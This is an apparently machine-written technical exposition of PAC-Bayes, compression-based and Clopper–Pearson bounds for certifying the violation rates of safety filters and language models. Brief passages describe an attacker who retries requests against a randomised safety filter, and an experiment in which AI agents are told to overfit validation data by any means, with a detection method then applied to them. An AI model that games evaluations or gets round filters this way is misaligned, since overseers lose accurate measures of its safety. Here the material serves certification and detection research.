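For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin for the interval of thresholds is 0.025. If filters drawn from Q let through 0.5% of the sample on average, their average true violation rate is at most 3.0%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gave a bound of 1.7% for any single real threshold, but it relies on the structure of thresholds, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound requires only a prior.

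The bound holds for every Q at once, so the developer can search for the Q that minimises it. For a closely related bound, Alquier shows that the best Q has a density proportional to p(h) exp(−λR̂(h)), where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. This distribution, the Gibbs posterior, moves the prior's weight towards filters with few observed violations, and a larger λ moves it further.

### The proof

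Write G(h) for the gap R(h) − R̂(h). The difficulty is that Q depends on the sample, so we cannot treat a filter drawn from Q as fixed in advance. The change-of-measure inequality replaces an average over Q with one over P. For any function φ of the hypothesis,

E_Q φ(h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp(φ(h)).

To prove it, we rewrite the average under P as an average under Q by multiplying by p/q, so E_P exp(φ) is at least E_Q exp(φ − ln(q/p)). The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the latter is at least exp(E_Q φ − KL(Q‖P)). Taking logarithms gives the result.

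We apply the inequality to φ = 2nG², so we need an upper bound on E_P exp(2nG²). For a fixed hypothesis, the gap G is usually no larger than about 1/√n, so 2nG² is rarely large. Maurer showed that, for each fixed hypothesis, exp(2nG²) averages at most 2√n over samples. The same bound therefore holds when we average over hypotheses drawn from the prior P. Since P does not depend on the sample, we can swap the two averages, so E_P exp(2nG²) also averages at most 2√n over samples.

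By Markov's inequality, E_P exp(2nG²) is therefore at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever this is the case, the change-of-measure inequality gives

2n E_Q G² ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

for every Q. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

The union bound needed a separate bad event for each hypothesis. This proof has only one bad event, that an average over the prior is too large, so the number of hypotheses doesn't matter.

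Swapping the averages requires the loss to be jointly measurable in the hypothesis and the input. The Durst–Dudley filters violate this condition. Every filter's true violation rate is 100%, but with a uniform prior P on y and Q = P, the divergence and the average observed rate would both be 0, so the bound would be false.

A tighter version replaces 2G² with kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), where a is the average observed rate and b the average true rate. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) counts this version among the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds known. For the interval of thresholds, it lowers the limit from 3.0% to about 0.95%.

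### Point masses on a countable class

If the class is countable, Q can put all its probability on a single hypothesis h. The divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), and the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n)) / (2n) ).

This is the weighted union bound with an extra term, ln(2√n), which is 5.3 for n = 10,000. The extra term widens the margin from 0.020 to 0.025 for the class of 101 thresholds, and by less than 0.001 for a filter of 1,000 bits.

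The extra term is the price of a bound with no parameter to set. Alquier's version has a parameter λ, and a margin of

λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

With the best λ, this equals √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which is exactly the margin from the weighted union bound when Q is a point mass. But the developer has to fix λ before seeing the sample, and the best λ depends on Q, which depends on the sample. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) shows that in a countable class, each hypothesis can have its own λ without loosening the bound, but this method does not carry over to distributions. Trying a suitable grid of values for λ instead adds a term that grows only like ln ln n.

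Foong and colleagues do not settle whether the tighter kl version needs its extra term, a question they trace to John Langford's 2002 thesis. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) removes the term for single hypotheses in a finite class with equal prior weights, where its bound reduces to the one obtained from the union bound.

Even in a countable class, a distribution over several hypotheses can have a smaller divergence from the prior than a point mass on one. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats each prompt for a language model as a hypothesis, with a prior weight equal to the probability that a language model assigns to its text. A point mass on the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a divergence of 39.6 nats, or 26.9 if the model defining the prior is first given a short description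 of the task. If Q is spread evenly over k prompts, the divergence is the average of their individual divergences minus ln k. Spreading Q over many prompts that work equally well therefore tightens the bound.

### The cost of precision

If the prior P is continuous and Q is a point mass, the divergence is infinite because Q gives probability 1 to a hypothesis that has probability 0 under P. The bound is then vacuous. Making Q narrower increases the divergence.

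Suppose a model has one real-valued weight w. The prior is N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training settles on w = 1, and the developer takes Q to be N(1, s²), so s is the size of the random noise around the trained value. For a posterior with mean m, the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = (m² + s² − 1)/2 + ln(1/s),

which for m = 1 is s²/2 + ln(1/s). The margins below are for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

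| Noise s | Divergence in nats | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.028 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Reducing the noise by a factor of ten adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Encoding another decimal digit of w adds the same amount, since a digit has ten possible values and takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats. Specifying w exactly would take infinitely many digits.

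Wilson explains the saving from a wide Q in the same terms. If any weight drawn from Q is acceptable, a sender can use the choice of weight to encode part of another message. The divergence is the number of bits left after subtracting those recovered this way.

For a single weight, high precision adds little to the margin, which reaches 1 only when s falls to about 10^(−8,700). But if the weights are independent under both P and Q, their divergences add. With 1,000 weights like this one, the margin is 0.34 at s = 0.1 and 0.59 at s = 0.001. A weight that has no effect on the model's decisions can keep its prior distribution, and it then adds nothing to the total divergence.

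More noise lowers the divergence but may raise the average observed violation rate. Alquier shows that if a graded harm score changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, noise of size s in each of d weights raises the average score by at most Ls√d. A good Q therefore adds as much noise as possible without making the model perform much worse. PAC-Bayes bounds are smallest for models whose performance drops little when their weights are changed at random, a property researchers call flatness.

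### From a randomised model to a deployed one

The bound limits the average violation rate of models drawn from Q. An average of 2% could mean that every model has a rate of 2%, or that one model in fifty always violates the specification and the others never do. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 2%, a model drawn from Q has at most a one-in-five chance of a rate of 10% or more.

A developer usually deploys one fixed set of weights, such as the centre of Q. If Q is continuous, the centre has probability zero, so its violation rate could be 100% without affecting the average. In practice, nearby weights often behave similarly, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

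One remedy is to deploy the randomised model itself and draw new weights for every request. The bound then applies unchanged, but the model may give different answers to the same input. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, object that a patient being tested for breast cancer needs a single, consistent diagnosis. In a safety filter, randomness also helps an attacker who can retry. If a filter drawn from Q has a 5% chance of letting a particular unsafe request through, an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once.

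Alternatively, the developer can draw one set of weights from Q and keep it. Blanchard and Fleuret's *Occam's hammer* (2007) bounds the error of the drawn hypothesis, and later authors call such results disintegrated bounds. In Alquier's version, ln(q(h)/p(h)) for the drawn hypothesis replaces the divergence, and the failure probability δ covers both the sample and the draw. In the Gaussian example with s = 0.1, this term is 2.8 nats for a draw of exactly 1 and 1.0 for a draw of 1.2, and it averages 2.3 over draws from Q. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) instead uses the Rényi divergence, which is at least as large as the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the orders used there.

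Disintegrated bounds hold only for the Q produced by a training procedure chosen in advance, whereas the standard bound holds for every Q. A developer who draws ten models and keeps the best must also divide δ among the ten draws. The certified weights are the trained weights plus noise. Reducing the noise scale s brings them closer to the trained weights, but each tenfold reduction adds 2.3 nats per weight to the bound's complexity term.

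Other methods certify a deterministic model built from Q. A majority vote violates the specification only on inputs where at least half of the models under Q do, by probability, so its violation rate is at most twice their average. An average of at most 2% thus guarantees at most 4% for the vote. Leblanc and Germain improve on this factor of two with an exact formula. For any model h, let a be the average violation rate of Q on inputs where h complies, and b the average on inputs where h violates. Then, provided a and b differ,

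R(h) = (E_Q R − a)/(b − a).

If the average is 2%, a is 1% and b is 60%, the rate of h is 1.7%. A developer cannot observe a and b on future inputs, so the method needs lower limits on them, which the paper derives for majority votes. Its bounds for single classifiers are up to twice as tight as those of earlier methods, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate the exact term that must be added to a PAC-Bayes bound when it is applied to the centre of Q instead of the average over Q. This term is the loss at the centre minus the average loss under Q, measured on the true distribution, minus the same difference measured on the sample. They show that it shrinks as the sample grows if the loss and the model are smooth. The violation loss jumps from 0 to 1, so their result does not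 apply to it directly.

Margin-based methods do cover such losses. They count a decision as safe only if it is correct by a clear margin, so that small changes to the weights rarely reverse it. The observed rate of unsafe decisions in the bound therefore includes decisions that are correct but only narrowly.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) leaves the deployed model unchanged and certifies a simpler surrogate. The deployed model's violation rate is at most the surrogate's rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose both models are filters, the surrogate has a certified rate of 2%, and the two disagree on 100 of 10,000 fresh requests. Hoeffding's inequality limits the true disagreement rate to 2.2%, so the deployed filter lets through at most 4.2% of unsafe requests. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, their sum holds with at least 90%. The method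 needs extra data, but the requests used to measure disagreement don't need labels.

A developer with spare labelled data can test the deployed model directly, since the model is fixed before the test. Foong and colleagues compared this approach with PAC-Bayes bounds on artificial one-dimensional tasks with 30 to 60 examples, where holding out data is especially harmful to learning. They tuned both the prior and the form of the bound to these tasks, but exact binomial bounds from held-out data still gave better guarantees.

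Finally, the developer can round the weights. The class is then finite, a point mass has finite divergence, and the bound covers the single deployed model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) take this approach in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, with models that check other models' outputs for safety. In the Gaussian example, suppose the developer rounds w to the nearest 0.1 and gives each rounded value the probability that N(0,1) assigns to its rounding interval. A point mass at 1 then has a divergence of 3.7 nats. Rounding to the nearest 0.001 raises this to 8.3 nats, so each further digit again adds 2.3. Coarser rounding reduces the divergence but may change the model's decisions, so the developer has to count violations after rounding, and the certificate does not cover the original weights.

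## Trained neural networks as members of a finite class

Textbooks treat a neural network's weights as real numbers, which makes the class of networks that training could return uncountable. But a file stores the weights as finite strings of bits, and under that description the class is finite. The finite-class bound then covers every network in the class, including the one the developer deploys. Both descriptions give valid guarantees, but with very different margins.

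### Networks with real-valued weights

A network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each.

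A half-plane filter is a single unit, and its VC dimension equals its number of weights. Deeper networks can have a VC dimension well above their number of weights, because a real weight has infinitely many digits and later layers can extract them one after another. For piecewise-linear networks with W weights and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the dimension can reach c·WL log(W/L) and never exceeds C·WL log W, where c and C are constants. For activation functions made of polynomial pieces, the same paper proves that the dimension is at most a constant multiple of WU, where U is the number of units.

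*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, May 2026) proves more generally that almost any fixed architecture has finite VC dimension, even if its weights can be arbitrarily large. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets, closed under operations such as union, complement and projection, in which every set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. One such structure contains all polynomials and the exponential function, which are enough to build ReLU units, attention and most other standard layers. A network built from these layers, as a function of both its weights and its input, belongs to the same structure, so it cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets.

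The theorem covers transformers, the architecture of most language models, for a fixed input length. It gives a sufficient sample size of C(K + ln(1/δ))/ε², where K depends only on the architecture. It doesn't supply a usable value for K, so a developer can't compute a certificate from it. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish between standard architectures.

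The condition on the layers excludes the earlier sine filter, which blocks x when sin(αx) > 0 and has infinite VC dimension if the frequency α is free. No o-minimal structure contains the sine function, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. Some o-minimal structures do contain sine restricted to a bounded interval, where it has finitely many zeros. Limiting both the frequency and the inputs to bounded ranges therefore makes the VC dimension finite.

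### The price of counting stored values

If a model's weights take up b bits, the model belongs to a class of at most 2^b hypotheses, so ln M in the finite-class bound is at most b ln 2. Wilson uses this point to argue that countable-class bounds apply to models with continuous parameters, contrary to common belief.

Counting works surprisingly well for small models. The table uses n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The linear filters compare a weighted sum of 99 scores with a threshold.

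| Filter | Margin from counting stored values | Margin from the classical VC bound |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit threshold | 0.027 | 0.107 |
| One 64-bit threshold | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Linear filter, 100 weights of 16 bits | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Linear filter, 100 weights of 64 bits | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The counting bound does not use the fact that thresholds cannot shatter two points, but it still gives a smaller margin than the classical VC bound because the VC bound's constants are so large. Counting would give the larger margin only if a threshold took more than about 325 bits. Both margins are much larger than the 0.012 that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives for any real-valued threshold.

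The number of examples required by the counting bound grows in proportion to the number of weights. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. A margin of 0.1 then requires about 4.4 trillion independent examples. Reducing each weight to 4 bits lowers this to 1.1 trillion. If the 16-bit model had no violations on the sample, the tighter bound for that case would still require about 890 billion examples to certify a violation rate of at most 10%.

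A covering argument for real weights gives a similar complexity term. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, bound the covering number with a grid of weight values. A ReLU network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and weights between −1 and 1 has about 30,400 weights. For this network and a million examples, their formula adds 33 nats per weight to the logarithm of the class size, the same as storing each weight in 48 bits. Each extra layer adds about 5 nats per weight, because it can amplify the rounding errors of earlier layers. Like the earlier covering-number bound, this one does not apply directly to the violation loss.

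Petersen and Zech caution that such results are only upper bounds. These bounds do not show that a network with more weights than examples must perform badly on new data.

### From counting to compression

In the weighted union bound, the margin for a hypothesis depends on its prior weight, not on the number of hypotheses. For networks, Wilson uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives a hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)). K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h in a fixed, prefix-free programming language.

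No algorithm can compute K(h) for every h, but the length of any program that produces h is an upper bound on K(h). One such program is a compressed file of the network's weights plus a script that loads them and runs the network. The developer can fix the script and the architecture before seeing the data and treat them as part of the programming language. The bound is then the size of the compressed file plus a few bits to make the code prefix-free.

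To obtain a certificate, the developer trains the network by any method, compresses it, measures its loss on the training data and puts the file size into the bound.

The choice of programming language matters less here than in the earlier examples with filters. Adding a compiler turns a program in one language into a program in another, so switching languages changes K(h) by at most the length of the shortest compiler. Wilson puts this length at kilobytes or less and calls it negligible beside terabytes of training data. But it matters with small samples, since an extra kilobyte alone produces a margin of 0.53 for n = 10,000, compared with 0.002 for a billion independent examples.

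With ten million independent examples and a margin of 0.1, the file can be at most about 36 kilobytes, so the 16-gigabyte model would have to shrink by a factor of more than 400,000. General-purpose compression cannot do this, so researchers train networks in a form that compresses well. One method fixes random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, then trains only a short vector w, which gives the full weights θ₀ + Pw. A short seed for a random number generator reproduces θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain only the seed and a rounded version of w. Wilson reports that a 2022 paper used this method to certify, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

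### The first bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. The words in a document depend on one another, so they are not an i.i.d. sample. The second problem is the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of a word). This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a bounded loss, does not apply.

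Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues solved both problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), first circulated in 2023. They treated a whole document as one example and used its average loss per token. The sample size n is then the number of documents, which is far smaller than the number of tokens. They also considered dividing the text into chunks of fixed length and sampling those independently. This gives more examples, but the guarantee then covers new chunks from the same fixed collection of text, not new documents.

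Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess bounds the loss, and the certificate covers this smoothed model. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the smoothed model gives each token a probability of (1 − α) times the original one, plus α/V. For α = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss cannot exceed 22.3 bits, and smoothing raises it by at most 0.015 bits on any token.

Their compression method, SubLoRA, combines two restrictions. The first, low-rank adaptation, writes the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. The second computes the entries of those matrices from a short vector, as in the θ₀ + Pw method. Low-rank adaptation alone gave vacuous bounds on how often the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, and the short vector alone gave models that predicted text poorly. With both, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models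 with more than 800 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with over 9 billion tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a bound on the loss is non-vacuous if it is below 15.6 bits per token, the loss from uniform guessing. The larger models had better bounds.

### Treating tokens as examples

Later bounds use individual tokens as the examples, which increases the sample size enormously. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* proved a bound of this type in 2025, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate it as follows. Let D be the number of training tokens, and let

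C = ( |h| ln 2 + ln(k/δ) ) / D

be the model's description length in nats per token, where k is the size of a small grid of settings for the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where R(h) refers to the smoothed model, R̂(h) is the original model's loss on the training text and Σ measures how much that loss varies.

The tokens no longer have to be independent, because R(h) is now defined as the average, over all positions in the training text, of the expected loss on the next token given the tokens that actually came before it. At every position, the gap between the actual and expected loss has mean zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the gaps largely cancel, as independent errors do. The guarantee therefore applies to newly drawn next tokens in the contexts of the training text. Unlike the guarantee of Lotfi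 and colleagues, it does not directly cover new documents.

The 2025 paper obtained its description lengths by rounding trained weights to about 4 bits. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 4-bit weights come to 0.2 bits per training token and C is about 0.14. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the terms that don't involve Σ then add about 2.0 nats to the training loss. Neither number depends on model size. For comparison, uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats. At 1 bit per parameter, the same terms would add about 0.64 nats.

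### Requential coding

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues published a method that compresses models trained with this rule to roughly 1 bit per parameter by encoding the training process instead of the final weights.

An older method, prequential coding, encodes the training data in order, using the model's current predictions to shorten the code for each batch. Anyone with the code can decode the data, repeat the training and recover the model. However, the code has to specify the exact text, including its unpredictable parts. For a model of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

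Requential coding uses two models, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that trains on text it generates. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a known random seed. An encoder selects one so that the chosen batch is a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and records only its number. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Each number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, which is small when the two models nearly agree. A decoder can regenerate the same batches from the seed and the recorded numbers, and so rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data.

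On character-level OpenWebText, with 2 billion training tokens, the certified loss fell from 1.51 nats per character for a student with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 for one with 247 million. Uniform guessing over the 96 possible characters has a loss of 4.56 nats. With 20 tokens per parameter, the 247-million-parameter student's certified loss was 0.26 nats above its training loss. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with up to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a larger collection of web text. Their bounds were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. All these bounds hold with 99% confidence.

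Running the encoder would take far too long because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead sampled the batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences. This works because the bound requires only that a code of the stated length exists. They estimate that for a 100-million-parameter model, the random code length would be within 1% of its expected value with 99% probability.

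These certificates cover text prediction, where every token of training data is an example. Checking a safety specification requires a judgement on each output, and such judgements are much scarcer than tokens. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would need about 35 billion independent judged requests for a margin of 0.1 on its violation rate.

### Describing the recipe instead of the weights

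A description can be much shorter if it only has to convey what the developer learned from one dataset. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that do machine learning research. An agent trains many models on a training set and compares them on a separate validation set. The validation set can influence the final model only through the agent's choices, so the relevant class contains one model for each set of choices the agent could have made in response to the validation set.

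In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each model it submitted beat the best so far on the validation set. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. The union bound over these sequences gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points for 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence. The calculation does not depend on the number of weights in the models, and the certificate covers the agent's own model.

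In another experiment, a second agent described the winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from only that prompt and the training data. Across eight tasks, 32 tokens were mostly enough. In a language-modelling example, performance held up with prompts as short as 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 50,000 validation examples, the union bound over all 32-token prompts gives a margin of about 0.06. The bound applies to the reproduced model, not the original. It also requires that the agent reading the prompt not depend on the validation data, which is difficult to ensure if that agent's training included public datasets.

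Bertran and colleagues also tested whether compression fails for overfitted models. They gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise their scores by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Another agent could not reproduce these false gains from a short prompt. The test identified all the overfitted models and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

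### Wilson's case against VC dimension

Large networks can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random, yet the same architectures generalise, meaning they perform well on new data, when trained on real labels. A 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues presented this as a challenge to existing theory, and many researchers concluded that deep learning needed a new account of generalisation. Wilson argues that it does not, because PAC-Bayes and countable-class bounds already describe this behaviour.

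VC dimension depends only on the class, so it gives the same margin for a network trained on real labels as for one trained on random labels. Rademacher complexity has a similar weakness, because its bound is vacuous for any class that can fit every labelling of the sample. The weighted union bound instead depends on the particular network that training returned. To reproduce 10,000 random yes-or-no labels, a network must contain about 10,000 bits of information about them. If a network of that description length makes no errors on 10,000 examples, the exact form of the bound gives an error rate of at most 50%. This is also the network's true error rate on fresh random labels. A network that fits real labels can have a much shorter description, and therefore a better bound.

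In Wilson's view, a good learner combines a very large class with a preference for simple members of it. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that increases with the power of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, but it uses the high powers only when the data require them. VC dimension measures the size of the class but not this preference. Structural risk minimisation includes such a preference, but Wilson notes that researchers usually use it to choose a model of intermediate size rather than to justify an arbitrarily flexible one.

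The requential results support this account's prediction over the one made by counting. Qiu and colleagues found that, at a fixed loss, the code became shorter as the number of parameters grew by two orders of magnitude. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened as the model began to memorise. Wilson is a co-author of both this work and the first language-model bounds, so much of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators. The certified losses are also still well above the measured ones, so the bounds show the direction of these effects better than their size.

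### Certificates for a compressed substitute

Many of these certificates apply to models that developers would be unlikely to deploy. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), SubLoRA restricts training so severely that the model performs substantially worse. Requential coding certifies the student model, but developers would normally deploy a model trained directly on real data.

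Wilson replies that models trained by adjusting only a short vector often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that the fact that a network can be compressed so far is itself informative. He adds that the newer bounds for models with billions of parameters do not rely on this restricted training.

Another reply is to extend the substitute's certificate to the original model by adding a bound on how often the two models disagree. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two image classifiers, using SubLoRA substitutes and bounds that each hold with 99% confidence.

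| Dataset | Original's test error | Certified error of substitute | Certified error of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.50% | 2.45% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | 20.15% | 35.06% |

The compressed part of each substitute was only 30 to 40 bytes, because most of the learning had already happened on a separate part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the compressed part barely improved the model, if at all, so the certificate for that substitute is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. A substitute trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest gave a lower certified error for the original network, 17.36%.

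Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave the language model unchanged and replace its internal activations at one layer with a combination of a few features from a fixed dictionary. Their class contains one substitute for each possible subset of the dictionary, and their bound adds the measured difference in loss between the substitute and the original. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound becomes non-vacuous at about 50,000 samples. But they fix the original model before drawing the samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, and they acknowledge that this would give a tighter bound. Their method is therefore the weaker certificate, but they defend it as a link between generalisation and the model's internal structure.

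### When uniform convergence fails

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a deeper objection by showing that uniform convergence can fail even if we restrict the class to the models that training typically returns, all of which perform well on new data. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, presented below with round numbers.

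Suppose each request has a label y, +1 if it is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The filter's input for each request is one informative number, equal to y, and a million random noise values whose squares add up to about 20,000. Training multiplies each of 10,000 requests by its label and adds up the results to get the weights. On a new request, the informative number contributes 10,000 towards the correct decision, while the noise contributes about 2,000 in a random direction. The filter makes a mistake only when the noise is at least five times its typical size in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million.

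Reversing the sign of all the noise in the sample gives a mirrored sample that is exactly as probable as the original. A filter trained on the mirrored sample is just as accurate on fresh requests, but it gets every request in the original sample wrong. For each of those requests, the weights contain the reverse of the request's noise, which contributes −20,000 and outweighs the 10,000 from the informative number. The mirrored filter therefore has an observed error rate of 100% on the original sample and a true error rate of almost zero. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a wide ReLU network that they trained to separate points on two concentric spheres.

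The example does not contradict any upper limit on the true rate, because the true rate here is far below the observed one, whereas a safety guarantee fails when it is far above. But the example does restrict what description lengths can certify. The weighted union bound, with an extra ln 2 in its numerator, also limits how far the observed rate can exceed the true one, so it must give the mirrored filter a margin of about 1. Mirrored samples are as probable as real ones, so filters trained on real samples must usually have margins of about 1 too. Any code fixed in advance therefore needs roughly 28,850 bits or more for a typical trained filter, which makes the bound vacuous for a filter that is almost always right.

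A filter that keeps only the informative number has a very short description and makes no errors, so the weighted union bound certifies it easily. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed this kind of remedy in 2020. They defended uniform convergence by applying it to a simpler surrogate and separately bounding the difference between the surrogate and the trained model. In the example, the two filters disagree on about three requests in ten million, so the method of Bazinet and colleagues would transfer the certificate with only a slightly weaker bound. Requential coding has a similar rationale. Much of the information in a training set determines details of the model that do not affect its performance, and the student's code leaves most of them out.

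The objection therefore counts against bounds on the exact trained network more than against Wilson's general claim. It also means that methods based on description length must sometimes certify a substitute for that network, however good the compression.

### Why training finds compressible networks

A small file is enough to certify a network, but it does not explain why training produced a network that compresses so well. Ordinary training minimises the loss without regard to file size.

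Wilson gives a partial explanation based on volume. Flat solutions, whose weights can change considerably with little effect on the loss, need fewer bits to describe. As a network gains parameters, flat solutions occupy a growing share of the weight settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to end at one. Wilson cites two experiments by other researchers as evidence that the training algorithm does not cause this preference for flat solutions. In one, gradient descent on the whole dataset performed nearly as well as the usual method, which uses small random batches. In the other, researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and that network performed competitively with trained networks on new data.

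If this is right, the bias toward simple functions comes mainly from the architecture, but it is unclear why so many weight settings produce simple functions. Wilson regards why larger models have a stronger bias as an open question. Until someone answers it, a developer has to train and compress each new model to find out whether its description is short enough for a useful bound.

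## Certifying one trained model against a safety specification

A developer who can collect fresh labelled examples after training can certify the model without a short description of it. The model counts as a single hypothesis fixed before those examples were drawn, so the size of its class is irrelevant. Certifying the model on its training data saves labels, but the bound must then account for the class through prior weights.

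### An exact bound from fresh data

As for any filter fixed before the test, the number of violations k among n held-out examples has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin with bias R(h). Hoeffding's inequality only limits the tail of that distribution, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, calculates it. The bound is the largest violation rate p at which k or fewer violations would still have probability at least δ. For k < n, it solves

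Σ C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

*The Simplest model of Generalization* calls this proof, which takes a few lines, the world's easiest. A violation count is surprisingly low if, at the true violation rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is less than δ. The bound falls below the true rate only when the observed count is surprisingly low, which happens with probability less than δ.

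For the filter that let through 50 of 10,000 unsafe requests, the exact bound is 0.63% with 95% confidence, compared with 1.7% from Hoeffding's inequality. Leboeuf and colleagues recount that John Langford's 2005 tutorial classed such results as test bounds, which can evaluate a finished classifier but cannot help train one.

Many people instead use the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, rejects this approximation for safety work because the actual confidence level falls well below the stated one when the true rate is near zero. If no violations are observed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero, even after only five tests. The Clopper–Pearson bound has at least its stated confidence level at every sample size.

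### Clean records and rare harms

If the model has no violations in the test, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, and the bound is

1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n,

or about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this formula for a detector of AI-written text, and finds that 2,995 clean human documents are needed to certify a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand. A violation rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

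A model has to be much safer than the certified rate to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million tests without a violation. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A single violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The developer must fix n in advance, so they cannot then keep testing until the bound is acceptable.

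The tests also have to be independent, and *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that prompts with a shared author or a common ancestor may not be. Suppose a red team writes 300 attacks and a program turns each into 10,000 variants. That makes 3 million prompts, but if all the variants of an attack succeed or fail together, they count as only 300 tests and support a bound of 1%.

Nazeri and colleagues bound the chance of a harmful response to a single prompt with two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals. They split δ equally between the two sides, so the upper bound is about 3.7/n when none of n sampled responses is harmful. In their comparisons, each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, with responses of up to 128 tokens. None of the sampled responses was harmful, so the lower bound was always zero. The upper bounds ranged from 3.8% (about 95 responses) to 28.4% (about 11 responses).

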